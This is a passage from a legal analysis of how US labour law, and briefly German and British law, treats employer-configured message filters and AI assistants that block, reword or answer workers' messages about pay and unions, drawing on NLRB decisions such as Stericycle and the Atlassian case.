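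The *Register Guard* test gives a split result for the night-shift message. "Night shift gets a dollar less" is plain talk, and an employer that lets staff chat about football on the same channel could hardly block it. "Who will raise it with HR together?" is closer to asking colleagues to wear green. An employer that consistently barred all appeals for support might be able to block that question, which is what makes the message an attempt at group action.

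Software can make unequal treatment easier to prove. Workers who suspect a filter of selective enforcement can test it by sending two similar messages and seeing which arrives, as Microsoft's employees did, whereas they would need witnesses to prove the same of a manager. The General Counsel can also obtain the filter's term list. A filter that blocks "negative sentiment" is harder to challenge on this ground because it also stops complaints about the coffee, so the employer can say that it treats all complaints alike.

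### Is an assistant equipment?

The *Caesars* majority wrote of "IT resources", and the Rio's rules covered its computers in general. An assistant that staff reach through company accounts, under a licence the employer pays for, fits that phrase easily. An employer could then reserve it for business and forbid staff to use it to draft a union leaflet. The photocopier is probably the closest comparison among the older cases, since both can help a worker produce a message that she then delivers by other means. An employer's claim may even be stronger than it was for email, because the 2014 majority relied on how little an extra email costs, whereas vendors often charge for AI by usage.

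Few employers restrict a general-purpose assistant to business use, though. Once staff may use it to word a leaving card or plan a holiday, the employer has opened it to personal matters and must not discriminate in what it forbids. Suppose the assistant will write a worker's invitation to Friday drinks but not her invitation to a chat about night-shift pay. The employer might cite *Register Guard*, which lets it distinguish invitations on behalf of an organisation from personal ones. That would help it against a union's meeting notice, but this worker belongs to no organisation and is only inviting her colleagues to talk. She seems to have the stronger argument, at least if the refusal came from a setting the employer chose and not from the model's default behaviour.

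The property argument also fits badly when the worker never asked to use the assistant. Many employers allow personal talk in their chat tool, where the assistant may check or reword messages as people send them. An employer that rewords a message there is changing what one employee says to another in a conversation it has allowed, which goes beyond declining to lend its equipment. No one has thought that owning a telephone entitles an employer to alter the caller's words. The *Caesars* majority did not consider anything like this.

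The majority accepted a ban on messages because workers could talk somewhere else. That alternative doesn't help a worker who hasn't noticed that the assistant dropped her appeal to colleagues, because she has no reason to look for another channel. The employer's best reply, that a company entitled to ban a message outright must also be entitled to soften it, is therefore weak when the worker doesn't notice the change.

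### When remote staff might qualify for the exception

The *Caesars* majority expected that email would rarely be employees' only reasonable means of communication, and it left later Boards to work out the limits of this exception. A remote worker who relied on it would have to explain why the alternatives the majority listed, including smartphones, personal email and social media, were inadequate. A team of ten with a private group chat would almost certainly fail. A recent recruit at a company with thousands of remote staff, who knows her colleagues only as names in a directory, would have a far better claim, because she has no phone numbers for them even if she owns a smartphone.

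The NLRB majority's answer to McFerran helps such a worker a little. The majority remarked that workers had organised even in units that would "arguably" come under the exception, such as travelling salesmen who saw each other in person only four times a year. Many fully remote companies bring their staff together about that often. The remark also helps employers, because the majority's point was that those salesmen had organised without company email.

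Hybrid workers would find this case harder to make. Two people who come into the office on different days are in much the same position as two people whose shifts never overlap, an example McFerran raised without persuading the majority. An employer could point out that each of them meets some colleagues, and the majority did not require that workers be able to reach everyone.

Even a successful claim might not help workers much. The majority left open whether the exception covers anything other than email, although many remote teams now communicate mostly by chat. Protecting only email would make little sense for those teams, but a future Board would have to decide whether to extend the exception. The exception also would not give workers a right to use the assistant, because they can write to each other without it. However, it should limit the filter, because blocking workers' messages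 would defeat the purpose of requiring the employer to carry them when workers have no other means of communication.

### Germany and Britain

German and British law start from the question of how a union can reach the staff, whereas the US decision *Purple Communications* concerned employees writing to each other and gave unions no access of their own.

On 28 January 2025, Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected three demands that IG BCE, a mining, chemicals and energy union, had made of Adidas (case 1 AZR 33/24). The union wanted the company to provide its staff's work email addresses (including those of future recruits), access to its internal social network, and a link on its intranet home page. The German constitution protects a union's efforts to recruit members, but the judges weighed this against the company's business and property rights and employees' right to control their personal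 data. They reasoned that a union can go into the workplace and ask employees for their addresses, and employees can then decide for themselves. The union had based its demand for the intranet link on a statute for federal public employees, which the court declined to extend to private companies.

The judges thus relied on the possibility of meeting people face to face, much as the *Caesars* majority did. A German union is still better placed than an American one, because a 2009 ruling of the same court lets it email staff at work addresses it already has, even if the employer has not agreed. But it must first collect the addresses, which is slow where many people are rarely on site.

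In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 2025 lets an independent union ask an employer for an access agreement, which can cover digital communication with workers as well as entry to the workplace. The union may use that access to meet, recruit, organise or represent workers, or to promote collective bargaining, but not to organise industrial action. If the two sides cannot agree, the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that handles disputes over union recognition, can impose terms, and an employer that breaches them risks a fine. The government scheduled the scheme to start in October 2026.

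The British right belongs to the union, so it would not help a night-shift worker who has no union and wants to write to her colleagues. It could still affect how an employer configures an assistant. If the assistant condenses a long union email into one bland line, or sorts it among the newsletters, the employer has technically delivered it, but few people will read it. A union negotiating digital access would do well to ask for terms on filters and summaries as well as the mailing list.

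## When is a message filter an unlawful workplace rule?

An employer that blocks all complaints on its chat tool, including those about pay, may pass the discrimination test in *Register Guard* and still break the law. The Board also reviews work rules for their effect on employees, and it can find a rule unlawful even if the employer has never enforced it. This review matters most where the employer allows personal messages, because *Caesars* lets employers ban them completely. The current test for work rules comes from the 2023 decision in *Stericycle*.

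### Reading a rule as a worker would

The Teamsters union challenged rules at Stericycle, a medical waste company, on personal conduct, conflicts of interest and the confidentiality of harassment complaints. In *Stericycle, Inc. and Teamsters Local 628* (2023), the NLRB majority adopted a new test, over one member's dissent, and sent the case back for reconsideration without deciding whether the rules were lawful.

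A rule that explicitly restricts protected activity, or that the employer adopted in response to such activity, is unlawful without any need for the test. The majority gave the example of a company that forbade staff to contact customers about union issues.

For any other rule, the General Counsel must first prove that it has a reasonable tendency to chill protected activity. The Board reads the rule from the perspective of an employee who depends on her job, is thinking of acting with her colleagues, and is not a lawyer. If she could reasonably take the rule to forbid that action, the General Counsel has met the burden, even if another reading is just as reasonable or the employer meant no harm.

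The employer can still keep the rule if it proves that the rule advances a legitimate and substantial business interest and that a more narrowly tailored rule could not advance that interest.

Two earlier tests are the background to the parties' dispute. Under *Lutheran Heritage* (2004), a rule that did not mention protected activity was unlawful if employees would reasonably construe it to forbid such activity, if the employer had adopted it in response to union activity, or if the employer had applied it to restrict protected rights. Under *Boeing* (2017), the Board weighed a rule's potential effect on those rights against the employer's reasons for it, and classified types of rules as always lawful, sometimes lawful or always unlawful.

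Much of the disagreement is about whose reading of a rule counts. A 2019 majority that refined *Boeing* held that a reasonable employee does not view every policy "through the prism of the NLRA". The 2023 majority conceded that this may be true of most employees. But it argued that if only their outlook counted, even an express ban on organising might be lawful, because it would not deter someone who had never thought of organising.

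This dispute matters less for filters than for handbooks. Everyone receives the handbook, including people who will never complain about anything, but an employee who sends only rotas and meeting notes may work under a filter for years without triggering it. Those who do trigger it have mostly written about a subject on the filter's list, so they are close to the reader the *Stericycle* majority had in mind.

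*Boeing* had one advantage for an employer choosing which filters to switch on, because it promised to say in advance which types of rule were lawful. The 2023 majority admitted that its own test would not bring complete certainty, but it thought *Boeing* went too far in pursuit of certainty by approving rules of a given type whatever their wording and wherever they applied. In *Boeing* itself, a defence contractor had banned cameras for security reasons, and the Board approved such bans for every employer.

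### Is a setting a rule?

These tests grew out of disputes over written policies. An employer would have a weak argument that an announced word list is a software setting and not a policy, because staff can read the list, it applies to everyone with an account, and it blocks the words on it.

The Board also does not require a rule to appear in a handbook. In August 2026, according to an NLRB (2026) case summary, it upheld a judge's finding that American Backflow & Fire Prevention, an Illinois company, broke the law by keeping a sign on its main entrance that prohibited unions. A pop-up that tells a worker she may not write "union" functions much like that sign.

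An unannounced list is harder to fit into the test, because an employee cannot misread a rule she has never seen. Her employer could argue that a secret list deters nobody, but she learns that a rule exists the first time a message is blocked with a notice that it "breaches company policy". If the notice doesn't explain what the rule covers, a cautious person will probably assume it is broad. She could ask HR what is prohibited, but the *Stericycle* majority pointed out that such a question reveals what the employee is planning. She could also test the filter with trial messages, as Microsoft's staff did, but each attempt would remain on the company's servers.

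The General Counsel can also challenge a filter without showing that it is a workplace rule, because stopping a message is conduct, and the general ban on interference covers it. If the General Counsel proves interference, the employer must show a legitimate and substantial justification. This approach suits a filter that discards messages without telling the sender, although a worker who never learns that her message was discarded is unlikely to file a charge.

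A classifier that blocks by topic has no word list, so the closest thing to a written rule is the category's name, such as "negative sentiment" or "workplace conflict". An employer that announces a broad category probably cannot defend it by showing that the classifier was secretly set to catch only abuse. The Board held in a 1966 case about Pueblo Supermarkets that "undisclosed limitations" on a rule's use do not make unlawful wording lawful.

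The opposite mismatch is probably more common. An employer announces a filter for harassment, which few people would object to, and the classifier also blocks a sharp complaint about pay. The rule's wording is fine, but the software misapplied it. Even if a worker wins a case over her blocked message, the filter may stay in use, because a 2021 decision, *AT&T Mobility*, lets an employer keep a lawful rule that it has applied unlawfully. The *Stericycle* majority left that decision in place.

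Standing instructions are the furthest from a traditional rule because the employer addresses them to the software. An instruction such as "Refer questions about benefits to the HR portal" doesn't prohibit employees from doing anything. But if an instruction leads the assistant to refuse help with a message about pay, the worker learns that the subject is off limits. The General Counsel would probably do better to challenge the refusal as conduct than to challenge the wording of instructions that no employee was meant to read. If the employer publishes its instructions, perhaps to be open with its staff, they become easier to challenge as a rule.

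### Testing the block on the night-shift message

Suppose the night-shift worker's employer allows personal chat but has turned on a "compensation" filter category to stop payroll leaks. The filter blocks her message with the notice "This message contains pay information and breaches company policy."

She would first argue that the test is unnecessary, because the employer has simply banned talk about wages. Even in the *Boeing* years, when its decisions were most favourable to employers, the Board counted rules against discussing wages and benefits among those that no employer could lawfully maintain. The employer would answer that its rule concerns payroll data and that somebody in IT worded the notice badly.

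If the Board accepted that answer, it would decide the case under the two steps. The General Counsel should easily win the first, since a worker who reads the notice could reasonably conclude that she may not mention pay. The employer's worry about leaks is irrelevant at that step.

The employer has a stronger argument at the second step, because payroll files hold bank details, tax numbers and the salaries of named people, which it has good reason to protect. But it could protect them with a filter that looks for account numbers, long lists of names beside amounts, or attachments from the payroll system. It could also apply the filter only to the accounts of people who handle payroll. A message like "Night shift gets a dollar less" contains none of that data. In 2007, a federal appeals court reasoned similarly about a confidentiality rule at the uniform company Cintas, finding that a narrower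 rule would have protected the company's information.

The employer's best remaining argument is technical, since its product may offer only an on/off switch for "compensation." That argument might have been persuasive when filters could only match words, but it is weaker now that a language model can tell a salary spreadsheet from a grievance. The employer also chose the product and has the burden of proof. If it left a vendor's category switched on without looking for a narrower option, it may struggle to show that none would have worked. This filter would therefore probably be unlawful.

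A ban on the word "union" explicitly restricts protected activity, so the Board would not need the two steps. The *Boeing* majority kept this rule for explicit restrictions. An employer might reply that it only wants to stop managers from making unlawful remarks about unions, but that would justify a filter only on managers' accounts.

The choice of test matters most for a block on "negative" posts. In 2016 the Board struck down a hospital's rule against "negative or disparaging comments", along with its ban on conduct that "impedes harmonious interactions and relationships". SHRM uses a similar rule to illustrate what *Stericycle* can forbid. Almost any complaint about pay is negative, so the General Counsel would satisfy the first step. The employer has a real interest in a civil workplace, but a filter for slurs, threats and personal insults would serve it with much less harm to protected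 communications.

Under *Boeing* the same employer would have a far better chance, because the majority there declared civility rules always lawful. One dissenter, Mark Pearce, objected that heated language is common when workers press a grievance. But in a 2020 case about Union Tank Car, the Board treated rules against disparaging the company as always unlawful when they covered conversations among employees. So if the Board went back to *Boeing*, a filter that removes insults would pass, but one that removes criticism of the company from staff chat could still be challenged.

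Holding a doubtful message for a manager's approval is probably no safer for an employer than blocking it. The Board has long regarded it as coercive to make employees seek permission before they act together, and a held message also shows the manager who is planning what.

### Written policies on using AI

Many employers also have a written AI policy, and the most common rule in such policies is probably a ban on entering confidential information into an assistant. Employers have good reason for this ban, since whatever staff type may end up on a vendor's servers. But if the policy defines "confidential" to include "personnel information" or "compensation", the night-shift worker could read it as forbidding her to ask the assistant for help with her message.

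A worker who sees her pay listed as confidential may well conclude that she should not discuss it anywhere, and the Board reads rules as a layperson would. Her employer could fairly reply that the policy restricts only what she types into a program, not what she tells colleagues. That argument may be even stronger if the Board treats the policy as a rule about equipment, because the employer could then forbid all personal use of the assistant.

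The nearest guidance on such wording comes from the NLRB's Division of Advice, which advises the regional offices on difficult cases. In a memo released on 30 March 2026, and summarised by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the Division considered a policy that treated anything an employee learned at work as confidential, with financial, marketing and customer information as examples. It applied *Stericycle* and found the policy lawful because, given those examples, reasonable employees could not take it to cover their terms of employment.

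That conclusion is debatable. "Anything learned at work" plainly covers a colleague's hourly rate, and a worker could consider pay financial information. Under *Stericycle* her reading need only be reasonable, even if a better one exists. But the *Stericycle* majority also told the Board to consider any examples in a rule, and a list of marketing plans and customer records suggests business secrets. Advice memos do not bind the Board, and Barnes & Thornburg regards this one as more lenient than earlier Board decisions under the same test.

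An employer writing an AI policy can avoid most of this uncertainty by naming what it wants to protect, such as source code, customer records and unpublished accounts, and stating that staff may discuss their own pay and conditions. A general statement elsewhere in the handbook is less reliable. In 2014 the Board refused to let a bus company use its separate "freedom of association" policy to defend other rules that were too broad.

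The memo is also relevant to what workers put into these tools. The employee in that case had posted on social media about working conditions and included a password-protected link to an internal meeting where people had discussed sensitive business information. The Division concluded that the post lost its legal protection because of the link, and that the employer could lawfully dismiss the employee, who had other ways to engage co-workers. An employer could make the same argument against a worker who pastes a leaked salary file into a public chatbot to help her write a complaint, since she could have made the complaint without the file.

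AI policies may also forbid apps that record meetings and take notes. In the *Boeing* years the Board held that employers could always ban recording. *Stericycle* ended that blanket approval, and its majority observed that photographs and recordings help workers document complaints, giving the example of a photograph of a manager's notice telling staff not to discuss their pay. An employer now needs a reason that fits its own workplace. Patient privacy is an obvious reason for a hospital, and it helped a medical centre in Flagstaff defend its limits on cameras in 2011. An office that bans note-taking apps only because managers dislike them would have more trouble defending the ban.

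### Which cases the General Counsel will bring

An employer might not be prosecuted even if its filter fails the *Stericycle* test. In memorandum GC 26-03, issued on 27 February 2026, Carey gave instructions to scale back cases about work rules. Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Legal Chief Calls for Lighter Policing of Workplace Rules* (2026) reports that she had found several pending cases with no evidence that a rule had harmed workers or been enforced, and that she called these a poor use of limited resources.

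Morgan Lewis' *NLRB General Counsel Issues Updated Case Handling Guidance* (2026) reports that NLRB regional offices are now to concentrate on clear violations, and that the memorandum's example is an outright ban on discussing wages. Perkins Coie's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Case Handling Guidance* adds that staff must consider the employer's industry and any legitimate justification, and that vagueness alone is not a reason to pursue a rule. This is in tension with *Stericycle*, under which ambiguity counts against the employer and the employer must prove its justification. A regional office that weighs the justification before issuing a complaint may end the case before the employer has to prove it.

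The "union" and "compensation" filters still look like priorities under this guidance, but the "negative" filter does not. However, the software enforces a filter every time a message matches, whereas a handbook rule can be forgotten. A worker with a screenshot of a blocked message has the evidence of enforcement that Carey found missing elsewhere.

She would need it quickly. Orr & Reno's *NLRB General Counsel Updates Case Handling Guidance* notes that people who file charges must produce their evidence within two weeks, and that regions must keep their requests to employers specific and limited to what the case needs. The employer holds the word list, the classifier's settings and the log of other blocked messages. A request for the setting that blocked her message would probably be narrow enough, but a request for the whole configuration might seem too broad.

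Regions must also dismiss a charge, or ask the worker to withdraw it, if the employer changes or rescinds the rule. This makes sense for a handbook, because everybody can see a change. But an administrator can switch off a filter in a minute and could switch it back on after the dismissal, perhaps without any employee noticing.

### What the Board has decided in 2026

The current Board still finds some work rules unlawful. On 11 June 2026 it ruled against the United States Postal Service, which, unlike most federal employers, falls under the NLRB because of a special statute. The Postal Service had maintained a rule against "collecting signatures on petitions, polls, or surveys" on its property and barred staff from posting material about their working conditions on its community bulletin boards. Both Republicans then on the Board took part along with Prouty, and the NLRB (2026) summary records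 no dissent.

The summary gives the result but not the legal standard, so the case is weak evidence that the Republican members accept *Stericycle*. They may not have needed it, because a ban on collecting signatures could fall under the Board's separate and much older precedents on soliciting support at work, which *Stericycle* did not change.

The decision is still useful for thinking about filters. Some employers block links to outside survey forms because criminals use them to steal passwords. Such a block would also stop a worker from polling her colleagues about pay. The employer would have a much better reason than a bare dislike of petitions, but it might still have to explain why it could not approve particular survey sites or warn staff before they click. (If the Board treated the link as a matter of the employer's equipment, *Caesars* might decide the case instead.)

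In March the Board also ruled against the packaging maker Dart Container over work rules that were too broad, according to another NLRB (2026) summary. The Board granted a default judgment because the company had not complied with a settlement, so the ruling is little evidence of how the members would decide a contested case.

Carey is seeking to overturn *Stericycle*, one of the targets in her August memorandum (GC 26-04), through a case about Honeywell International, the industrial manufacturer. Baisden, Primm and Veneman (2026), in *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board to Overturn Biden-Era Precedent*, presume that she wants to return to *Boeing* and its 2019 refinement. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, is more cautious, noting in *Watch This Space* that overruling a decision does not automatically revive the one before it, and that the Board might only narrow *Stericycle*.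 The Board could, for instance, keep the employer's duty to consider narrower rules but interpret those rules from the perspective of a less anxious employee.

The Board does not appear to have decided the Honeywell case yet. The NLRB's *Board Decisions* lists 20 rulings between 23 September and 21 October 2026, and Honeywell is not among them. *Stericycle* therefore remains the law for every filter and AI policy.

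The present test may be replaced before anyone uses it to challenge a message filter. A judge ruled in the Postal Service case in September 2023, and the Board took until June 2026 to finish it. The Board usually applies a new test to pending cases, so a worker who filed a charge over a "negative sentiment" filter this month could win before a judge under the present test and then lose before the Board under its replacement.

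## Who answers for what the assistant writes?

Unlike a filter, which can only stop or flag what a worker has written, the assistant under settings B and D writes its own text during a conversation about pay or a union. American labour law has detailed rules about what an employer may say in these conversations, but they assume that a person on the employer's side is speaking.

### What an employer may say about a union

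In setting D, the night-shift worker asks the assistant whether a union could help and gets an answer that her employer supplied. The employer is free to argue against unions. Under Section 8(c), which Congress added to the labour act in 1947, expressing "any views, argument, or opinion" is not an unfair labour practice if it contains "no threat of reprisal or force or promise of benefit". The section covers written and printed text and does not exclude text on a screen. So the assistant could tell her what union dues cost and that the company would rather deal with its staff directly.

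Under the Supreme Court's 1969 *Gissel* decision, an employer may predict harm from a union only if the prediction is "carefully phrased on the basis of objective fact" and concerns consequences outside the employer's control. An employer might be allowed to say that a named customer's contract lets it leave after a strike, if that is true. It would not be allowed to say "The night shift may not survive a union," because the employer decides whether to run a night shift.

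Employers often predict that workers with a union could no longer take a problem straight to their manager. From 1985, under *Tri-Cast*, the Board treated such general statements as always lawful. In *Siren Retail*, a 2024 case about Starbucks, it overruled *Tri-Cast* and began to judge them case by case under *Gissel*. Baisden and colleagues report that Carey argued for the return of *Tri-Cast* in a case about UPS Supply Chain Solutions, but *Siren Retail* remains the law unless the Board agrees. Case-by-case judgment matters more for an assistant than for a leaflet, because the assistant may reword what a lawyer approved. For example, it may paraphrase "a union could change how you raise problems with your manager" as "you won't be able to talk to your manager any more".

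In the same UPS case, Carey asked the Board to drop another 2024 precedent, which bars employers from making staff attend meetings about unionisation under threat of discipline. A worker who asks the assistant a question is hardly a captive audience, but new recruits would come closer to being one if the assistant ran compulsory training for all of them that included the company's case against unions.

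Unlike a leaflet, an assistant can ask questions, and chatbots often end an answer with a friendly one, such as "What's prompting your interest in a union?" If a manager asked this, it could be unlawful interrogation, which the Board judges by all the circumstances, including who is asking, what they want to know and how they ask. The employer could argue that a chat window is much less frightening than a manager's office and that the worker began the conversation. The worker could reply that whatever she types goes into a log her employer can read.

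During an organising campaign, an employer may not invite grievances while promising, even by implication, to fix them, because this suggests that workers don't need the union. An assistant's offer such as "Tell me what's wrong with night pay and I'll get HR to sort it out" could put the employer in breach of this rule. An employer that invited complaints before the campaign may continue that practice. The legal risk is therefore lower if the assistant has sent pay questions to HR for a year than if an administrator adds that instruction the week after union cards appear.

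### Whose words are they?

Who is responsible for an assistant's answer is decisive when the answer contains a threat. It hardly matters when the answer is lawful, because Section 8(c) protects noncoercive opinions no matter who expresses them.

The Act holds employers responsible for their agents. Under Section 2(13), whether the employer actually authorised an act or later approved it is not decisive. The Board also recognises apparent authority, which exists when employees would reasonably believe, in all the circumstances, that the speaker was reflecting company policy and speaking for management. A receptionist who regularly passes on the manager's announcements can bind the company in this way, unlike a colleague who repeats a rumour.

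Software is probably not a "person" and so cannot be an agent under Section 2(13), which refers to one "person" acting for another. That argument doesn't help an employer much, because the natural alternative is to treat the assistant as an instrument, like a loudspeaker, and its words as the employer's own.

The employer is clearly responsible when the assistant quotes text the employer wrote. In the NLRB's American Backflow case, a no-unions sign broke the law by itself, and employer text that an assistant quotes is no different. The employer is still responsible if the text is old or came from the legal department.

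The dispute is more evenly balanced when the model invents the answer. Suppose the assistant tells the night-shift worker that employees who join a union lose their shift premium, which nobody at the company wrote or believes. The employer would say that everyone knows chatbots make things up, that the screen warns of this, and that no sensible employee treats a machine's guess as a management decision. It might add that the same assistant gives her recipes, which she does not mistake for company policy.

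The worker would answer that the employer put the assistant in its own HR portal, under its own name, and told staff to ask it about pay and benefits. A company is still responsible when a supervisor, against orders, makes up a threat. A general warning that the assistant can make mistakes doesn't tell her whether this statement is one, and to find out she would have to ask HR whether she will lose the premium if she joins a union.

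A Canadian tribunal faced a similar argument in a consumer case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot had misinformed a grieving passenger about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. It applied the law of negligent misrepresentation, which has no force before the Board, but a worker's lawyer would have an obvious starting point in its reasoning that a company is responsible for everything on its website. The outcome of a Board case should depend mostly on how the employer presents the tool. A threat invented by an "HR assistant" that answers from the staff handbook is likely to count as the employer's, while the same threat from a general-purpose writing tool that the company merely licenses may well not.

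The employer has its best defence when the assistant's wording is a vendor's default. The vendor is a corporation, so it is a legal person and could be an agent, but the employer hired it to supply software, not to speak about unions. The employer may never have seen the default wording and may be unable to change it. The defence weakens once somebody complains, because the employer then knows what its staff are reading and chooses to leave it there.

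The same goes for a claim that the assistant's answer was an accident. In *Atlassian Corp*, the NLRB judge Susannah Merritt (2026) considered a similar claim about a person's mistake. Atlassian, a software company, had dismissed an engineer and offered her a severance agreement with secrecy terms that Board precedent forbids. The company said that HR had sent her an outdated version by mistake, and its lawyer testified that he had written a new template months before. Merritt was not persuaded, because the company did not call the HR employee to testify, the employee had sent versions with those terms twice, and nobody had told the engineer that she had received the wrong one.

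An employer can usually undo a coercive statement by retracting it promptly and specifically, telling the affected employees, and assuring them that it will not interfere again. The employer can use the prompt log to find exactly who received the false answer about the shift premium, but the log would also give it a list of everyone who asked about a union. A notice to all staff would avoid the need for that list.

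### Turning "together" into a private query

Setting B removes "Who will raise it with HR together?" from the worker's message and leaves a polite question about her own hourly rate. The setting contains no threat and no view about unions. The Board does not appear to have considered software that does this, but HR staff at Atlassian did something very similar by hand.

The engineer, Denise Unterwurzacher, had worked at Atlassian for about 11 years. In May 2023 she warned colleagues on a company-wide internal channel about a new review system that made managers rank staff against each other. With her co-workers' permission, she listed the excuses managers had given them for low ratings. Atlassian's lawyers took outside advice and concluded that the post was protected and that any discipline would break the law, but HR still called her in for coaching.

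An HR officer told Unterwurzacher that the post had been hurtful and offered a more constructive version, which would acknowledge the work put into the system and then say what might help. The officer also asked her to take future concerns to a manager or send a ticket to the service desk. The suggested wording resembles what an assistant produces when asked to make a complaint more professional, and the service desk corresponds to the HR portal.

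Merritt held that the coaching pushed Unterwurzacher away from protected group activity and into internal processes. She relied on two older decisions in which the Board found it unlawful to require staff to take all their work concerns through an internal channel. An employer using setting B would object that a suggested draft doesn't require anything. HR put the coaching on Unterwurzacher's file and noted afterwards that "future behaviors will tell" whether she had got the message. A suggested draft carries no such warning, unless the employer tracks who rejects the suggestions.

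Much therefore depends on whether the user can reject the draft. If the original stays on screen and one click sends it, the employer has only made a suggestion, and a worker who wants her colleagues to join her can still say so. If the software swaps the text as she sends it, she has no choice, and the effect on her colleagues is the same as if her message had been blocked. The difficult cases are those in between, where she could restore her wording but the polished draft is already in the message box. In the experiments on AI-assisted writing, most people left such drafts unchanged.

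The law of severance agreements helps her somewhat. Offering an unlawful agreement is a violation even if the employee doesn't sign, so Unterwurzacher's refusal did not excuse Atlassian. But an employee who refuses a severance agreement gives up money offered in exchange for silence, whereas a worker who deletes a draft loses nothing. Carey has also asked the Board to overrule the severance precedent.

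If an employer doesn't disclose that its assistant "turns group requests into individual questions for HR", a worker may not notice that the assistant has removed her appeal to colleagues. If the employer does disclose it, she can avoid the assistant, but the announcement is a work rule that discourages group requests, and *Stericycle* applies to it. Atlassian's published guidelines told staff to "Frame opinions, not demands". The company argued that this governed only delivery, not content. Merritt found the rule unlawful because workers who act together often make demands, and the rule made no exception for them. An employer could put those four words in its assistant's standing instructions without noticing a problem. Disclosure is still the better course because it forces the employer to write an instruction it can defend, such as one telling the assistant to correct spelling and remove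 slurs but leave requests to colleagues unchanged.

An employer that only wanted courteous messages can still be liable under Section 8(a)(1), because interference depends on the tendency of the conduct rather than the intent behind it. Bad intent does make the case much easier. Merritt inferred from Atlassian's earlier reprimand of Unterwurzacher, who had pressed HR to answer questions about new job titles, that the company wrote its rule against demands so that it could punish people who made them in future. An instruction to "discourage group complaints" would be even stronger evidence. If a model drops the appeal to colleagues without any instruction to do so, and the employer has not noticed, the employer is in roughly the position of one whose spell-checker changes a name, and a General Counsel is unlikely to choose that as a test case.

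The rewrite can also hurt a worker later. In May 2026 the Board upheld a ruling against Ellen Shen, a former Apple developer who sent mass emails and Slack messages to co-workers about what the judge considered her personal issues with management. The Act did not protect those messages, according to Bloomberg Law's *NLRB Affirms Apple Is Clear of Ex-Developer’s Labor Law Charges* (2026). So sending a complaint to many people does not make it a group complaint, and a worker may have trouble showing that hers was a group complaint if the rewrite removed her appeal to colleagues.

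An assistant's rewrite that removes an appeal to colleagues without the sender's knowledge looks like interference, most clearly when the employer's instruction caused the removal. Offering an optional draft beside the unchanged original probably isn't interference.

### When the software scores the tone

An assistant may also judge a message's tone, and an employer may act on that judgment. The rest of the Atlassian case concerns a dispute over tone. In June 2023 the company announced that it would abolish a layer of front-line managers. At an online meeting its co-founder Mike Cannon-Brookes, wearing the shirt of the Utah Jazz, a basketball team he part-owns, told doubters to go elsewhere if they wanted to "nark" (complain, in Australian usage). Unterwurzacher then posted a joke in Cannon-Brookes's voice on a staff Slack channel, about "dialling in from my NBA team's headquarters" to yell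 at people whose careers he had pummelled. Atlassian fired her days later for this and earlier posts.

A tone classifier could easily label that joke a personal attack, and Atlassian's guidelines already forbade "ad hominem attacks". Whether a worker keeps legal protection after sending such a message has depended on when the Board decided her case.

The NLRB's *Board Returns to Traditional Standards for Evaluating Employee Misconduct* lists the tests the Board used for decades in different settings. Under *Atlantic Steel* (1979), which governed outbursts at managers in the workplace, the Board weighed the place, the subject, the nature of the outburst and whether the employer had provoked it by its own unfair labour practice. For social media posts and most talk among colleagues, it looked at all the circumstances. A third, even more tolerant test covered picket lines. Under all three, the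 Board accepted that people arguing about their livelihoods lose their tempers.

In *General Motors* (2020) the Board replaced all of the old tests with its ordinary test of motive, known as *Wright Line*. It argued, among other things, that they had protected racist and sexist abuse that employers are expected to punish under anti-discrimination law. Under *Wright Line*, the Board decides whether the employer punished the worker for the abuse or for the protest, and abuse is no longer excused just because it happened in the heat of the moment.

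The Board first decided *Lion Elastomers*, a case about a manufacturer that fired a worker, under *Atlantic Steel* in 2020. After *General Motors* came out, the Board asked a federal appeals court to send the case back so that it could consider the new test. But the General Counsel at the time "made no effort" to apply that test, as HR Dive quotes the court, and in 2023 a new Board majority used the case to overrule *General Motors*. The Fifth Circuit (2024) set that decision aside, holding that the Board had gone beyond what the court sent the case back for and had violated the company's right to due process.

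On 23 September 2026 the Board concluded that its 2023 decision had not survived an appeals court's ruling and that *General Motors* still controls, according to Nutter. The new Republican majority thus removed its first precedent without having to argue that *General Motors* is the better rule. Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* notes that this route leaves the Board's view of outbursts uncertain and may make some other precedents easier to attack. One might be *Miller Plastic*, the 2023 decision on when one person's complaint is concerted, because another appeals court has vacated it in part. A future Board could also bring back the older tests in a case where the employer has proper notice, because the court objected to how the Board had overruled *General Motors*.

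In February 2026 a dissenting Fifth Circuit judge also criticized the motive test, calling it "an undertheorized byproduct of Chevron deference" (Campbell, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Impugns NLRB Impartiality In Scathing Dissent*). Chevron deference was the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024. The dissent does not change the law for now, but *General Motors* rests entirely on the motive test.

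Merritt ruled on 1 July 2026, when the 2023 decision was still the Board's stated law, so she looked at all the circumstances. The joke concerned job losses, contained no threat or obscenity, and appeared on an internal channel that existed for mock outrage. Cannon-Brookes had provoked it. Merritt counted one point against Unterwurzacher, who had time to think before posting. She ordered Atlassian to reinstate Unterwurzacher with back pay. The union lawyer Andrew Strom, in *Why Are Bosses So Thin-Skinned?*, thought the case was not particularly close, though he conceded that the test gives workers little guidance in advance.

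The reinstatement is not final. Human Resources Director's *Atlassian ordered to reinstate engineer sacked over Slack clash with leadership* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the matter is ongoing, and the NLRB's *Administrative Law Judge Decisions* has listed it as awaiting a Board decision. But Merritt also analysed the case under *Wright Line* and reached the same result, which now looks prudent. Colleagues had posted harsher jokes about Cannon-Brookes' wealth on the same channel, including one telling a "peasant" to get back to the mines, and there was no evidence that Atlassian had disciplined anyone else. The company had also changed its explanation, first citing a pattern going back to 2019 and then only this post. The Board might not accept the HR coaching as evidence of hostility, since an employer may sincerely want politer criticism, but the comparison with colleagues does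 not depend on that.

If an employer disciplines a worker over a message that an assistant scored as abusive, *General Motors* is the test today, and the score could help either side. An employer that disciplines everyone above a fixed threshold can say that it treats insults about pay and insults about football alike. But a scoring log would also list every message above the threshold, including those HR ignored, whereas Merritt had to find the comparable jokes in a long chat transcript. Nutter advises employers to document the specific misconduct, which a score does not do.

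The employer may also argue that software has no motive and that HR saw only the score, so it did not know the message was about pay. But most HR departments would read the message before disciplining the worker, and would then know what it was about.

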